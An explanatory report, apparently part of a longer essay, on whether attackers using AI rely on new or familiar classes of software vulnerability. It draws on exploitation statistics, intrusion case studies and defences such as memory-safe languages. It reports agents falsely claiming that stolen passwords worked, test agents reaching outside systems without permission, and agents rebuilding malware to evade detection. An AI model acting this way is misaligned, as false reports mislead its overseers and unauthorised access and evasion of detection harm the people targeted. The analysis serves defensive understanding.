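If agents found the planted weakness only when the broader rule applied, narrow checks would probably be the obstacle. If they found it only after the ordinary bugs were gone, the supply of easier targets would be a better explanation. If people found it and the agents never did, that would be much stronger evidence that models are tied to familiar patterns than existing studies can offer.

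## What does the record say about the novelty of AI attacks?

In documented attacks, people using AI have relied on familiar weaknesses and widely available tools. The new part is how much of the work AI agents do with little supervision. The record is thin, though, because investigators see only some of what attackers do and often can't tell whether AI was involved. The bugs that AI systems find for defenders are only indirect evidence of what attackers would use.

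### One way in is enough

An attacker needs only one flaw that works. If a hospital hasn't installed last year's update, the attacker can use a flaw that the update fixes. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. About 30% had been public for more than a year before the earliest evidence of exploitation. Old flaws stay useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to fix them. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

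An attacker who finds something new has a good reason to keep it secret, since disclosure usually leads to a patch. In a separate report, VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already exploiting them.

Such secrets can last a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. An attacker might be able to hide a new class of bug for even longer, because defenders wouldn't know what to look for.

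AI may be making ordinary zero-days harder to keep secret. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language for building websites, within six weeks of each other, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. If many people run similar models on the same code, they will often find the same bugs. An attacker would then have more reason to look for bugs those models miss.

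AI attackers' methods could therefore be less inventive than the published discoveries, because old methods are enough, or more inventive, because attackers hide their best ones.

### How often do attackers use bugs that AI found?

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined his own list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. He compared the resulting 1,061 vulnerabilities with the catalogue kept by his employer, VulnCheck, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them. Attackers had used four of the 14 against VulnCheck's decoys, real vulnerable machines that the company runs to observe them. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited.

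Verma reached the opposite conclusion from Securin's data, in which attackers had exploited four of 185 AI-found vulnerabilities.

| | VulnCheck | Securin |
|---|---|---|
| AI-credited vulnerabilities | 1,061 | 185 |
| Of those, exploited | 14 (1.3%) | 4 (2.2%) |
| Rate for all vulnerabilities | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| How the company calculated the overall rate | Exploited vulnerabilities of any age added to its catalogue in six months, divided by new CVE records | Exploited 2026 records, divided by all 2026 records |

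Most of the disagreement comes from the overall rates. VulnCheck gets its 1.4% by dividing attacks on both old and new vulnerabilities by the number of new ones, so the figure overstates the risk to a new vulnerability.

VulnCheck's figures allow a rough correction. The 1.4% implies about 35,000 new CVE records in the half-year, and attackers exploited roughly 200 of these, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Adding every vulnerability first exploited between one month and one year after publication raises the rate to about 1%, even though some of those date from 2025. By this estimate, AI-found flaws were exploited at a somewhat higher rate than other new flaws in VulnCheck's data as well. But Garrity's list may include older records that attackers had more time to exploit, so the difference might not be real.

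Securin's sample is very small. At the overall exploitation rate, we would expect about one of its 185 AI-found vulnerabilities to be exploited, with only about a 2% chance of four or more. The 95% confidence interval for Securin's 2.2% is roughly 0.6% to 5.5%, which includes VulnCheck's 1.3%.

The choice of software could also explain a higher rate. Verma's examples include flaws in Windows and the web server nginx, which attackers would want to exploit no matter who found them. A fairer test would compare AI-found flaws with other flaws in the same products, but neither company reports that comparison.

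Verma also found public exploits for 29 of the 185, or about 16%, compared with 4.1% of all 2026 records. (The article calls this five times as likely, but its figures give a ratio of 3.8.) A public exploit is code that somebody has posted, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in exploit code during 2025 to AI-generated examples, some of which don't work.

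All of these rates may rise. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) points out that the major AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May, so attackers had little time to use the findings before the end of June.

More importantly, neither company measured attacks carried out by AI. A flaw counts as an exploited AI discovery if a defender's AI system found it and a criminal exploited it by hand after reading the advisory. Flaws that an attacker's AI system finds and uses secretly don't appear in either sample. The rates are useful for deciding what to patch, but they are very weak evidence about whether AI attackers use new methods.

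### Are attacks coming sooner?

If attackers were using AI on a large scale to exploit newly disclosed flaws, the time between disclosure and attack should be shrinking. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend.

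Garrity, however, reports that VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both results can be right, because VulnCheck's median covers vulnerabilities of every age. Its counts suggest that attackers weren't reaching fresh flaws much sooner:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 days, including before publication | 38% | 39% |
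| 32 days to one year | 26% | 32% |
| More than one year | 36% | 30% |

The median fell mainly because very old flaws made up a smaller share of the total. The catalogues also cover different attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities against its decoys, and only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue.

Attacks sped up before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI discovery can't explain that drop. For 2025, Mandiant estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

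In demonstrations, models have produced working exploits from public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why this doesn't show up in the records. Defenders may be keeping up with the extra findings, or attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even if they did show attackers exploiting published flaws faster, that would not be evidence that the attacks were novel.

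### What investigators found in real intrusions

The best-known case is an espionage campaign from September 2025, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It searched for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the stolen data.

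The methods were ordinary. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, and its own programming focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". In an example of how Claude found and exploited a flaw, the flaw was server-side request forgery, a documented type. Claude also reported that passwords worked when they did not, and presented public information as important discoveries. An attacker has to check the results of an agent that makes such mistakes, and checking would be particularly difficult if the agent claimed to have found an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

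*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing categories in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

This result is weak evidence against new attacks because the method almost guaranteed it. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK and then looked for the matching entries. The entries are also broad. The one for exploiting a remote service would fit both an attack through a forgotten length check and one through a weakness nobody had described. Like a match at the top levels of CWE, a match this broad can't rule out a new class of weakness.

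Guru and colleagues consider it new that an agent can link many stages of an attack and decide what to do next, which ATT&CK has no entry for. The espionage group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but it stood out because it used an agent to carry them out. This new way of organising an attack could make attacks far cheaper without involving any new weakness.

Later cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal collective used AI to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. One of them broke into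 a software company through cross-site scripting.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so a new class of weakness would have fit the selection. The company instead says that AI gives attackers speed, scale and depth, and it considers the use of AI across the whole attack a greater risk than the mass production of exploits.

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) reports that attackers in phishing and malware campaigns repeatedly used familiar techniques "rather than novel capabilities". This finding covers attackers in general, so it is useful mainly as a comparison with Anthropic's cases. If most attackers use familiar methods with or without AI, the familiar methods in those cases aren't evidence of a limit specific to AI.

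In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies also reached outside systems without permission, in some cases through previously unknown vulnerabilities. But a previously unknown vulnerability can still be of a known type.

These investigations have large gaps. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use models they download and run themselves. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, so its cases show what attackers did with weaker ones. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

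### Defences that remove a whole class

If AI attackers mostly use known classes of weakness, defences that eliminate a class should keep working however many bugs AI systems can find. Patching one overflow leaves the attacker free to look for another. But if developers write the program in a language that checks every array access, an attacker won't find a forgotten length check to exploit, no matter how much computing power they use.

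Android provides the best evidence that memory-safe languages work. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities to below 20%. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, more than 90% of the memory-safety flaws disappeared, but an increase in other flaws would also have reduced the share. Even so, Lbath and colleagues rate memory-safe languages as the only one of 15 proposed mitigations with strong evidence.

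Removing a weakness also protects against new techniques for exploiting it. Return-oriented programming, for example, does not work against a program with no exploitable memory error. By contrast, the HTTP/2 attack that Codex helped to build got around a size limit that blocked only one way of exhausting memory. A defence that blocks a particular method of attack is therefore more vulnerable to an inventive AI system than one that removes the weakness.

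This argument has three serious limits. Android's improvement came mostly from new code. Much old C and C++ remains in use. According to Lbath and colleagues, language models have so far translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust, a memory-safe language.

Attackers can also switch to other classes of bug. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's report were in content management systems such as WordPress, many of them in plugins. WordPress plugins are mostly written in PHP, which already prevents most memory errors. Verma found that memory corruption made up only about 10% of the weakness labels on 2026 vulnerabilities with public exploits, while injection made up 24% to 31%. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection too, but they still have to define who should be allowed to see data such as a hospital record, because that rule can't be built into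 a programming language.

A new class of bug could defeat a defence that works perfectly against an older class. Spectre, for example, bypassed correct length checks, even in memory-safe languages.

Defences that limit the damage are the best answer to that last problem, because a defender doesn't have to predict the next class of weakness to benefit from them. For example, Chrome's Site Isolation keeps different websites in separate processes, so that an attacker who takes over one site's process can't easily read another site's data. Its designers started work on it before Spectre became public, and it turned out to help against Spectre too. According to Lbath and colleagues, it also covers 94 bugs of an older type, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one website reach another's data.

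None of the sources that Lbath and colleagues used to grade mitigations tested a mitigation against an AI attacker. This gap matters less for memory-safe languages, which protect software by removing the flaw, whoever is looking for it, than for defences that detect an attacker's behaviour. An agent may be able to change its behaviour until it no longer triggers alarms, as the Russian group's agents did with malware.

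### Could stronger attackers be different?

Today's attacks may not show whether AI systems can invent new classes of attack, because attackers may not need them. Suppose a system could invent one, but its operator only wants to steal a company's customer records. If a stolen password is enough, the attack would never require that ability, and the system's record would look exactly like that of a system that could only use known methods. As defenders fix the easy flaws, the more inventive system would start to behave differently.

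The evidence gives this argument some support. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were active before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Attackers may not have to wait long for similar abilities. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, appeared four months after Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. AI systems have already produced new techniques in research, such as the unfinished hidden request and the attack on HAWK, so the familiar methods in recorded intrusions don't show the limit of what AI can do.

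However, the argument only explains why an ability to find new classes of bug might go unseen. It isn't evidence that the ability exists, because it would apply equally to a system that could never find a new class. The argument also depends on easy methods running out, and there is little sign of that. For now, a stronger attacker could do enormous damage just by using known methods faster and against more targets.

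Easy methods of attack are already scarce on some well-defended targets, though, such as a fully updated phone, which is why brokers offer millions of dollars for a working attack on one. A government with a capable model would have a strong reason to try something new there and an equally strong reason to keep it secret. The public record is therefore least informative about these targets, where a new class of attack would be most valuable.

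Researchers also discovered new classes of bugs, such as SQL injection and Spectre, and made them public while ordinary overflows were still plentiful, because they were curious or wanted recognition. An AI system directed at unfamiliar weaknesses could find new classes too, as Kettle's work on Shared-Parser Confusion suggests. A new class found by AI might therefore appear in published research before it reaches attackers.
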